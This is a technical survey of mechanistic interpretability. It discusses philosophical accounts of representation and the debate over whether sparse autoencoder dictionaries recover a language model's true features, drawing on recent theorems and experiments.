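Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, which is the internal state, from its content, which is what the state is about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. Even if every method finds the same vehicle, its content can remain undecided.

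The philosopher Jerry Fodor described the difficulty in 1987, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies it to neural networks. Suppose that dogs activate some state in a person's brain, and that a horse in poor light activates it too. We could say that the state represents dogs and misrepresents the horse, or that it represents "dog or horse in poor light" and is correct in both cases. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because any error can be explained away by adding an "or" to what the state represents.

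Williams and colleagues report a standard philosophical definition on which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone else to form a false belief. By this definition, a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue does not deceive the reader. Suppose that a language model has a feature labelled "deception" that is active both on real attempts to deceive and on fiction about deception. The feature may represent deception and misrepresent the fiction, or it may represent "deception or fiction about deception" and be accurate in both cases.

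The longer description always correlates better with the state, since it includes whatever activates the state. Repeating the detection with new seeds and new probes does not help either, because they may find the same state, active on the same texts. Landau and Keren similarly argue that agreement between models shows that the models organise their inputs alike, but not what their states are about. Testing the state on fiction without deceit would show whether it responds to fiction in general, but not whether its activity on stories about liars is a mistake.

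The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, in books from the 1980s, tried to explain representation in terms of function. In Landau and Keren's summary, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or of helping the system respond to, and the system's history determines that function. If a state evolved because it helped animals respond to dogs, its activity in front of a horse is an error. Dretske could not explain such errors with information alone, because in his sense of the term a state can carry the information that a dog is present only if one is.

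Basing content on history has an odd consequence in Donald Davidson's Swampman example, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a living person. The copy behaves as the person would, but the classical theories imply that its states are about nothing because it has no evolutionary past. Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory also allows functions to come from learning and design, so Swampman would acquire contents as feedback stabilised its successful behaviour. This matters for language models, which are trained but have not evolved biologically.

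On this approach, the content of the "deception" state depends on what later layers do with it, so identical activations could have different contents. If later layers use the state to decide whether to warn a user about a suspicious message, then activity while the model reads a novel is an error, because it produces a needless warning, and the state represents real deception. If they use it to predict what a liar in the text will say next, the same activity improves the prediction, so it is not an error, and the content includes fictional deception.

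### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests. A pattern of activations represents a property $Z$ if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about $Z$.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, be wrong about $Z$.

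A probe that predicts $Z$ well on new examples shows that the first criterion is met. Its average error puts an upper limit on $H(Z \mid h)$, and therefore a lower limit on the mutual information between $Z$ and $h$.

Use is harder to test because nobody can see directly how later layers decode $Z$. Harding therefore lets probes stand in for them, and admits only probes that could plausibly resemble what those layers do, such as linear ones that are no larger than necessary. Let $a$ be a change to the activation, and let $g_Z(h)$ be the probabilities that a probe assigns to the possible values of $Z$. The change must make every successful probe of this kind less certain about $Z$, while probes for any other property $Y$ go on giving nearly the same answers:

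$$H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{KL}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0$$

The second expression measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. If such a change makes the model's output worse in an expected way, the model uses the information.

The words "in an expected way" exclude accidental damage. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent and "are" at 1 per cent. If the model uses information about number, removing that information should bring the two verbs to about 50 per cent each. A shift to "was" at 99 per cent and "were" at 1 per cent might also make the answer worse, but the model would still distinguish singular from plural.

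To test for misrepresentation, the researcher moves the activation towards the true value of $Z$ and checks whether the output improves. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If correcting only that information makes BERT rate the sentence as more grammatical, this supports the explanation.

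### Yetman's alternative

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps most of this but proposes four conditions, which together are enough for a state to represent a feature of the world or of the input:

- Information: the state carries information about the feature.
- Exploitability: the system can adjust its behaviour to the state in a way that fits the content. Someone who could use a map only to soak up spilt milk could not exploit its information about streets.
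- Behaviour: exploiting the information enables behaviour related to the feature that holds up when circumstances change slightly.
- Role: the state is a working part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Harding's verdicts apply to one task at a time. Yetman thinks this is too narrow, since a map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just how they made one trip.

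Yetman also drops the misrepresentation criterion. Its rationale is that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. But accuracy alone explains neither, because the same map can lead to success or failure depending on how it is used. A driver who consistently holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is correct only about the highways.

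These examples show that accuracy and success do not always go together, but Harding requires only that error be possible. The highway map meets that requirement because it misrepresents the side streets even if nobody drives down them. Dropping the criterion also makes it harder to avoid the disjunction problem, since a state that could never be wrong could be taken to represent everything that activates it. Yetman does not specify how a state gets its content, so the four conditions do not determine whether the content of the "deception" state includes novels.

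### Idle features and useful quirks

Requiring use separates whether methods can find a state from whether the model uses it, which the robustness view tends to join. A state that every method finds may go unused, at least some of the time. Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, is an example. As Yetman recounts, researchers trained a linear probe to read from its activations whether each square was empty, "mine" or "yours". When they changed the activations so that a square switched owner, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the model does use this information. Late in a game, however, it often computes its next move before it has computed the board, probably because almost every empty square is then a legal move. A probe could still read the board correctly from a later layer, but a researcher could not tell from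 the probe's accuracy that the model had already chosen its move without using the board.

An internal state peculiar to one model can also strongly influence that model's behaviour. When BERT judges whether one sentence follows from another, it tends to accept any conclusion built from the first sentence's words. A model that relied on this shortcut alone would infer "the cat chased the dog" from "the dog chased the cat". Yetman supposes that an internal state tracks the overlap in words and drives these judgements. A differently trained model might lack this state, and only one method might find it in BERT, but explaining BERT's answers would still require it. Whether the state meets Yetman's behaviour condition depends on the setting, because the shortcut works on many common datasets but fails on one designed to defeat it.

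A defender of robustness can accept that the idle board state is real and that the evidence for the quirk is weak until someone finds it in another way. But the two cases show that the number of successful detections does not measure how much the model uses a state.

### Showing use takes several interventions

Researchers cannot directly observe whether a model uses a representation, and a single intervention can wrongly suggest that it does or that it doesn't. An ablation may have no effect only because a second route carries the same information. Yetman therefore suggests rerunning the model on the same input and removing each suspected cause in turn. Researchers can then remove both causes together.

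An intervention's effect on behavior can also be misleading evidence that a representation is used. Baker and colleagues discuss a region of the frog's brain that responds to small moving objects and triggers the strike at prey. A stroke there might disrupt hunting, but not by changing what the region indicates about prey. To guard against this kind of error, Harding recommends training several probes for each property, checking many other properties for side effects, and comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size. When two properties usually occur together, researchers can also look for inputs where only one is present.

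Testing for use with several interventions is again robustness analysis, applied to causes. It also has the weakness that worried Wimsatt, because interventions that rely on probes trained on the same examples may all go wrong together. Requiring use therefore still calls for independent tests, but they must now agree that the representation affects later computation in a way that fits its proposed content.

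Even complete agreement about a state's effects may not settle what it represents. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain drives the strike at prey, but they still disagree about whether the region represents food or small moving objects. Harding accepts that when two properties always occur together in the training data and no intervention can separate them, there may be no fact about which one the model represents. A "deception" state that was equally useful to the model on real lies and fictional ones could be such a case.

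## The view that models have true units which a good dictionary recovers

An intervention can show that a direction affects a model's behavior without showing whether the direction is one part of the model or a blend of several. Realists about features believe there is a correct way to divide an activation into parts. They think a model builds every activation by adding a few items from a fixed stock, and that dictionaries differ because each captures only some of those items.

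### Activations as sums of a few directions

The realist case starts from a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis:

$$f(x) = A z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's vector for an input $x$, with $d$ entries. The columns $a_i$ of the matrix $A$ are fixed directions, and $z_i(x)$ is zero when concept $i$ is absent and larger the more strongly the concept is present. The vector $z(x)$ is sparse, meaning at most $K$ of its $M$ entries are above zero for any input. The number of concepts $M$ can be much larger than $d$.

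*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the vector is a sum of this kind. Linear accessibility is the stronger claim that a single projection $b_i \cdot f(x)$ recovers each $z_i(x)$ to within a small error. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to $K$ if any method of reading is allowed, but roughly with $K^2$ if the reading must be linear.

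A linear probe can miss a concept that is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two concepts share one dimension and the model stores $z_1 - z_2$. If the two seldom occur together, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, reading positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each, however rarely the concepts occur.

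### Why a sparse description can be unique

When there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many choices of $z$ give the same vector, and sparsity does not always narrow them to one. Imagine four directions that rise at the same angle towards north, south, east and west. A vector pointing straight up is north plus south, but it is equally east plus west. To rule out such clashes, realists assume that for some $\gamma > 0$,

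$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma \|v\| \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

If two sparse descriptions $z$ and $z'$ gave the same vector, their difference would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries and $A(z - z')$ would be zero. The condition then implies $z = z'$.

Even if a known set of directions gives each vector only one description, a different set might describe the same vectors equally well. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of choosing between sets with an example. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning could invent the word "sidewalktree" and save a word each day. But a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", and a sidewalk on its own would need another new word, such as "notree". The words "tree" and "sidewalk" are enough to describe all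 three scenes.

Their first theorem makes this precise. Suppose that a dictionary with $M$ directions, using at most $K$ at a time, satisfies the condition above and describes every vector exactly. Suppose also that the inputs are rich: every combination of $K$ directions occurs, and their strengths vary freely enough that the observed values do not all fit into finitely many smaller subspaces. Now take any rival dictionary that also describes every vector exactly and has no clashes of its own:

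- It cannot get by with fewer than $K$ directions at a time.
- If it matches the original in both $M$ and $K$, it is the same dictionary in a different order.
- If it has fewer than $M$ directions, it must sometimes use at least $2K$ at once.

Peng and colleagues call the directions of the original dictionary, with their activities, atomic features, or atoms.

The second result has a simple geometric reason, easiest to see when $K = 2$. By richness, each plane spanned by two atoms is also spanned by two of the rival's directions. The tree–sidewalk and tree–bench planes meet only along the tree direction, so the rival's two matching planes must meet along that line too. Without clashes, they can do so only if they share a direction there, which means the rival also has the tree direction.

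### Undersized dictionaries and the commonest atoms

The uniqueness of the right dictionary could easily count against the hypothesis, because sparse autoencoders learn different features when researchers change the width, or even just the seed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and answer it with a second theorem, the recovery principle, which concerns dictionaries that have too few features, reconstruct activations only approximately and are trained on a particular collection of text.

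Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and rank the atoms from commonest to rarest. For a dictionary of width $m$, let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms ranked below $m$. The dictionary recovers atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\, T(m)$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary widens, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer atoms meet the condition, so larger dictionaries recover a growing list that starts with the commonest. Dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different text, should therefore differ mainly in how far down the list they reach and in which atoms are common in their text. The theorem requires that training come reasonably close to the lowest possible error, that the dictionary use the right number of features at a time, and that no atom always accompany another.

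Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, reached the same ordering more simply. They assumed that concepts have perpendicular directions and that each feature represents only one concept. Under these assumptions, training amounts to allocating a limited number of features, and the best allocation gives one to each of the most common concepts.

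The recovery principle gives only a weak guarantee. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the width. Ignoring the unknown constant, that is 100 atoms for a width of 10,000 and 1,000 for a width of a million, so the guaranteed share falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. In simulations with known atoms, the trained dictionaries recovered a much larger share.

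Hierarchies break the requirement that no atom always accompany another, since a text about a pet dog is always also about a pet. A third theorem covers them. Peng and colleagues illustrate what should happen as more features become available for one small family of concepts:

| Features available | Directions learned | Active on a text about a cat | Does one feature cover all pets? |
|---|---|---|---|
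| 1 | Mostly pet, with some cat and dog | The only feature | Yes |
| 2 | Pet plus cat; pet plus dog | Pet plus cat | No |
| 3 | Pet; cat; dog | Pet; cat | Yes |

The general feature disappears at the middle size through ordinary feature splitting, then returns. The middle row also uses only one feature per text, while the last row uses two, so a dictionary that allows too few active features can split "pet" even when it is wide enough.

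Hierarchies also weaken the uniqueness result. If "dog" never occurs without "pet", one can subtract some of the pet direction from the dog direction and raise the activity of "pet" on texts about dogs to compensate. The sum is unchanged, and each feature is active on the same texts as before. For such concepts, the theory determines when a feature is active but not its exact direction.

### Three predictions

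The theorems make predictions that can be tested without knowing the atoms. Peng and colleagues tested them on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search software can compare with others. They trained TopK dictionaries at nine widths from 512 to 131,072 on about 90 million such vectors. They then paired features one to one and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity of its directions was at least 0.7, the threshold Paulo and Belrose had used.

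The first prediction is that many features of a small dictionary have a match in every larger one. At width 4,096, 72.6 per cent of Gemini features and 69.4 per cent of Nemotron features had such a match. Matching by activity on the same texts gave 59.7 and 66.4 per cent. These results are evidence against the idea that widening a dictionary simply replaces broad features with narrower ones.

However, persistence was lower at width 32,768, at 48.5 per cent for Gemini and 38.9 per cent for Nemotron, even though features had to be matched across fewer and more similar dictionaries. Random variation between seeds may explain part of the fall, since only 54.5 per cent of Gemini features at that width had a match when only the seed changed. Common features were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the recovery principle implies. But common patterns also appear in more training examples,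 so they might be easier to learn reliably whether or not they are atoms.

The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different text share features. The team compared dictionaries trained on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it, and found that 26 to 59 per cent of features matched between pairs. For principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, at most 15 per cent matched, with a median of 1 per cent. The similarity of the texts therefore does not by itself make every method agree. Principal components are a fairly weak baseline, though, because each one depends on how much everything else in the collection varies. The full collection also contains the texts of the other four, so some pairs of dictionaries shared training data.

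The third prediction is that sufficiently wide dictionaries recover both general and specific concepts. The team used labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, cities and species, and looked for the single feature that best identified each category. On average, dictionaries of the two largest widths recovered the categories best at every level of all three hierarchies. For cities, the team had to include a question such as which continent the city is in, because no dictionary reliably detected the continent without it.

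Words beginning with "a" show a general feature vanishing and returning. The table gives the share of test words on which the broadest "a" feature was active:

| Width | Words in "ah" | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate features had replaced the "a" feature for most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as". But the team had also let larger dictionaries use more features per text, from 32 at the small widths to 128 at the largest. When they allowed 128 at every width, the dip disappeared. This fits the theory, which requires the right level of sparsity, but the return of the "a" feature is therefore not good evidence for the effect of width.

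The threshold also matters, because a cosine of 0.7 doesn't rule out blends. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is far too close to be chance in thousands of dimensions. But if "tree" and "sidewalk" are perpendicular, an even blend of the two has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so "sidewalktree" would count as a match for "tree", even though the theory is meant to distinguish them. A threshold of 0.8, which the team also tried, excludes an even blend but still allows one with somewhat more tree than sidewalk.

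A matching direction also does not guarantee a matching feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes features that appear to have recovered a concept by this measure but stay inactive when the concept occurs. The activity results are therefore an important second check, and the first prediction passed it at width 4,096.

### Would two training runs find the same dictionary?

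Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask a question that does not presuppose atoms. They call a type of sparse autoencoder nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data must give nearly the same directions and nearly the same activities, apart from the order of the features and their signs. For encoders $g$ and $g'$ with dictionaries $D$ and $D'$, one reordering $\Pi$, which may also flip signs, has to satisfy both conditions:

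$$\|g(x) - \Pi g'(x)\| \le \varepsilon_z \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|D - D'\Pi^{\top}\| \le \varepsilon_D$$

This is necessary for recovering true units but not sufficient, because two runs could agree on the same wrong answer.

Nelson and colleagues name three properties of ordinary sparse autoencoders that hinder the recovery of a model's true units. Activities cannot be negative, so dictionaries often contain a direction and its opposite as separate features. Directions may clash, as north, south, east and west did above. The encoder, a single multiplication followed by a cutoff, may be too simple to find the best sparse description even with the right dictionary. They prove that with some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different features, so agreement between directions is not enough to show that two autoencoders agree on which features are active.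 They also prove near-identifiability for dictionaries with low reconstruction error and few clashes among the directions that occur together, provided the activities are varied enough.

They then removed the three obstacles one after another. In each cell below, the first figure is the average cosine between matched directions from two runs, and the second is the overlap between the sets of features active on the same input, where 1 means identical sets.

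| Version | Artificial data | Pythia-160M, a small language model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.61; 0.11 | 0.81; 0.40 |
| Negative activities allowed | 0.94; 0.49 | 0.87; 0.63 |
| Penalty on clashes added | 0.93; 0.49 | 0.86; 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.999; 0.997 | 0.80; 0.38 |

The artificial data were sparse sums of fixed directions, and the version with all the changes recovered almost the same dictionary every time. On Pythia, that version had the lowest reconstruction error of the four but was slightly less stable than the standard one. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimisation. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions, in which case there is no single dictionary for a better encoder to recover. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

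### Concepts on curves

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that some concepts do not fit the formula well. They found that, in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, activations for days, ages, temperatures and colours lie along smooth curves and surfaces, or manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the shape matters to the model's behaviour. They describe an activation more generally as a sum of points on a few manifolds. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray.

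A curve has no natural list of directions. If the days of the week lie on a circle, any two perpendicular axes in its plane locate them equally well, and so do seven features, one for each day. Two training runs could therefore produce different but equally faithful dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama and found that all five spread each manifold over many more features than it has dimensions. For years, for example, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

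Peng and colleagues reply that atoms can produce curves. They picked twelve month-related features from their widest Gemini dictionary and recorded only how active each was on the 366 dates of the year, ignoring the features' directions. A plot of these activities showed the same curved arrangement of dates as the full vectors, and eight colour features did the same for colours. This result shows that a curve does not refute the theory, but it is only weak evidence for the theory. The team chose the features by inspection, and a dictionary that cut a curve into pieces would probably also produce twelve features that each cover a stretch of the year.

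The two accounts differ on what should happen in much wider dictionaries. If the months are atoms, their features should persist alongside any narrower ones, but if the dictionary is dividing up a curve, features for shorter stretches should keep replacing those for longer ones. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million features in which only the most common concept was a manifold, and the error on that manifold fell slowly as more features were assigned to it. The manifold took up so many features that the dictionary found only 3 million concepts. But when they trained small autoencoders on artificial manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped dividing the manifolds early. They leave open which case describes real models.

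### Economical parts and the parts a model uses

Even if every vector were a sparse sum, the theorems would identify its most compact description, which might not be what the model computes with. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) is explicit about this in a related result, which identifies the minimal set of features when their number is unknown.

In the earlier punctuation example, the sparsest dictionary had one feature for commas and one for other marks. These would be the theory's atoms even if the next layer used only the more general quantity "punctuation". A realist can reasonably answer that real activations are far more varied. If the strengths of "punctuation" and "comma" varied independently, one feature per mark would no longer be enough. But then the identity of the atoms depends on the richness condition, which nobody has verified for a production model.

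The tests of the atomic theory could not show that a model uses the atoms, because the vectors are the final output of an embedding model and no later layer takes them as input. Peng and colleagues call the residual streams of language models a natural next step. In a residual stream, researchers could also intervene on a proposed atom and on a blend such as "sidewalktree", and see which better predicts what the later layers do.

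## The view that features belong partly to the dictionary

Realists expect a good enough dictionary to recover the model's own parts. Sceptics reply that every dictionary reflects both the model and the choices of the person who trained it, and that better training will not change this. They point out that the training objective does not depend on how the model produced an activation or what later layers do with it. Two networks that computed in different ways would therefore get the same dictionary if their activations were the same.

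### Giraffes and attributes

A thought experiment shows how misleading a dictionary could be. Suppose a network draws whatever animal the user asks for. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and the next thirty layers draw a picture from those numbers alone. The second half has no variable for "giraffe". Given suitable numbers, it would draw a unicorn even if the training data contained no unicorns.

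Suppose that a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on activations from the second half, using requests for hundreds of kinds of animal. For simplicity, let the attributes lie along fifty perpendicular directions, each with the value 1 for a giraffe. Describing the giraffe by its attributes takes fifty active features, with a total activity of 50. A single feature that points at the giraffe's activation needs an activity of only $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7. Both descriptions are exact, so the objective favours "giraffe", and a wider dictionary may add "fat giraffe". These labels would be accurate but would not help anyone understand how the network draws. Variables that are useful for computing often combine freely, with many active at once, which a sparsity penalty discourages.

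Language models are less exposed to this problem because they perform many tasks and any one text calls for only a few. Furriness and tail length are irrelevant to a passage of Latin, so they are sparse across all text even if they are always active together when a text mentions an animal. A dictionary with limited room may also do better with features for fifty attributes than with features for a thousand animals. But this defence weakens as dictionaries widen, because a wider dictionary has more room for the thousand animals.

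### Must everything in a model be a feature?

Many experiments support the weak claim that models represent some concepts as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is that models represent everything this way, and that each direction stands for something a person could understand in isolation. If so, a long enough list of features would describe the whole computation. Finding more directions adds little evidence for the strong hypothesis.

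Some directions may mean nothing outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and a direction that served as a counter in a model would match nothing in the text, so the examples that activate it most strongly would show no pattern. Other knowledge may have no direction at all. A chess program can move its knights legally without storing the rule anywhere, if the rule is implicit in the way many parts work together. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. Even when a feature clearly responds to Arabic text, the model could be recognising either the alphabet or the grammar.

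It is also unclear which concepts are simple enough that each should have its own direction. "Dog" could be one concept or a family of breeds, and dictionaries of different widths divide such concepts differently.

### Splitting and stitching

In feature splitting, narrower features replace a broader one as dictionaries get larger. In a well-known example, a smaller dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three in its place, one for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text.

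Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether dictionaries of any width contain canonical units, meaning a list of features that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into others). They compared eight dictionaries for OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

The researchers tested completeness by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, which they call stitching. If adding a feature improves the reconstruction, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and the reconstruction includes it twice, so the researchers have to remove the overlapping features. They could not try every combination, so for GPT-2 they treated a feature as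 new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. They used this rule because adding such features tended to improve the reconstruction.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest directions in the smallest dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smallest dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on text where this feature was active than on other text, while the second-smallest dictionary's error was 0.29 higher. So the smallest dictionary was missing information about "make sure", rather than just representing it more coarsely.

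Most of the other features represented the same information as the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely. Some, however, resembled several of the smaller dictionary's features at once, which simple splitting does not explain. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape using two at a time, while nine features, one for each combination, need only one at a time. A wider dictionary can therefore reduce its sparsity penalty by learning a feature for "blue square".

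Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. This second dictionary had 2,304 entries, used about four of them for each direction, and accounted for 55 per cent of the variance. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The team also showed GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of one feature's entries and asked which of five features they belonged to. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

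These results show that the directions in a wide dictionary have a lot in common, but they are weaker evidence that "Einstein" is a compound in the model. Like the first autoencoder, the second favours sparse sums, so it would find shared parts in any set of directions that form clusters. It also left 45 per cent of the variance unexplained, which may include whatever is specific to Einstein.

### What each architecture can find

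The rule for when a feature is active also affects what a dictionary can contain. It determines the shape of the region of activation space where a feature can be active, and a concept whose activations fill a region of a different shape will not get a clean feature. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out these shapes for three common rules:

| Rule | Where a feature can be active | Concepts it suits |
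|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from all others |
| TopK | In pyramid-shaped regions | Those that differ in angle and all need the same number of features |

They first tested this on artificial clusters of points in a plane, where each cluster stood for a concept. No straight line could separate the clusters near the centre from the rest. They scored features by F1, which combines the share of a feature's activations that fall on the concept with the share of the concept's cases that activate the feature. A perfect match scores 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. In a second test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK brought the error on a cluster below 20 per cent of its variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of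 dimensions, while ReLU and JumpReLU used more features for clusters with more dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues then built an autoencoder called SpaDE, in which a feature's activity depends on the distance between the activation and a learned point. Its best features scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. SpaDE also scored highest on parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and on image classes in a vision model. But it also relies on an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and it can divide a concept too finely. The experiments covered only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a text can be about many things at once.

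According to Bhalla and colleagues, a dictionary of directions captures a curve by spanning the space that contains it, while a dictionary of points places landmarks along it. Failing to find a feature for a concept in a ReLU dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent the concept. Agreement between ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries is also weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and SpaDE, because ReLU and JumpReLU both assume a flat boundary.

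### Oddities that follow from the objective

Some strange results would appear even with a perfect encoder. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies the best possible solution to the reconstruction objective with an L1 penalty, leaving the encoder out entirely. Take two features $d$ and $k$ of such a solution, each of which is sometimes inactive. Let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions, $z_d$ and $z_k$ their activities, and $\mu_k$ the average of $z_k$. Then $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and largest values that

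$$\frac{z_k - \mu_k}{\mu_k}$$

takes on inputs where $d$ is inactive.

Let $d$ be "dog" and $k$ be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is inactive too, so the expression is always −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so both features must point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a general feature and a separate, more specific one that is active only alongside it. Splitting avoids the conflict by replacing "dog" with features for individual breeds, which are never active together. Absorption avoids it by turning "dog" into "dogs other than labradors".

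Dorrell checked this condition on about 3,700 features of a GPT-2 Small dictionary and found no violations among 14 million pairs. The condition is not trivially true, because it failed for the same dictionary on French, German and computer code, which differ from the dictionary's training text. For example, a feature for French loan words was active on so much of French Wikipedia that a grammatical feature was never active without it.

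The objective also explains some results that look like discoveries about the model. Some dictionaries contain pairs of features that point in opposite directions and are active on a large share of tokens. Dorrell shows that, when the penalty is small, the best dictionary for a single quantity uses such a pair if the quantity is above its minimum on more than half of the inputs. With unlimited width, the optimal dictionary gives every data point its own feature, for the same reason that "giraffe" was better than the fifty attributes. Features can therefore keep splitting long after they stop matching any useful concept.

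The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal, and they apply to the L1 objective, not to TopK. Within those limits, they mean that a researcher who finds no general "dog" feature in a wide dictionary cannot conclude that the model has no general representation of dogs.

### Changing the objective

If the objective causes these problems, a different objective might remove them. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the reconstruction error with a measure of how much the model's output changes:

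$$L = D_{KL}(\hat{y}\,\|\,y) + \varphi \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Here $y$ is the model's normal set of probabilities for the next token, and $\hat{y}$ is the set it produces when the dictionary's sum replaces the activation. The model itself stays fixed. The second term is the usual sparsity penalty, with weight $\varphi$. In a third version, they also required activations in later layers to stay close to their normal values. The table compares three dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small that do similar damage to the model's predictions:

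| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in the model's prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Much of what the standard dictionary describes therefore matters little to the output. The end-to-end directions were also less tightly clustered, which suggests less feature splitting. But the purely end-to-end version badly disturbed the later layers, so the model may have reached the same output through an unusual computation. Its features also varied considerably between seeds. Adding the later layers to the training objective largely fixed both problems.

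End-to-end training accounts for how the model uses its activations, but it would not recover the drawing network's fifty attributes. A dictionary of animals would reproduce every picture in the training data with fewer active features than a dictionary of attributes, so it would also score better on the end-to-end objective. The two dictionaries would give different results only when someone asked for a new animal.

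Matryoshka dictionaries address splitting and absorption directly. Bussmann and colleagues add up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

$$L = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ features. A separate rule, BatchTopK, limits how many are active. Since the first features must also work alone, they cannot leave gaps for later ones to fill.

The team saw such gaps in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not activate on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features had both a feature for "Lily" and a general feature for female words that still activated on "Lily".

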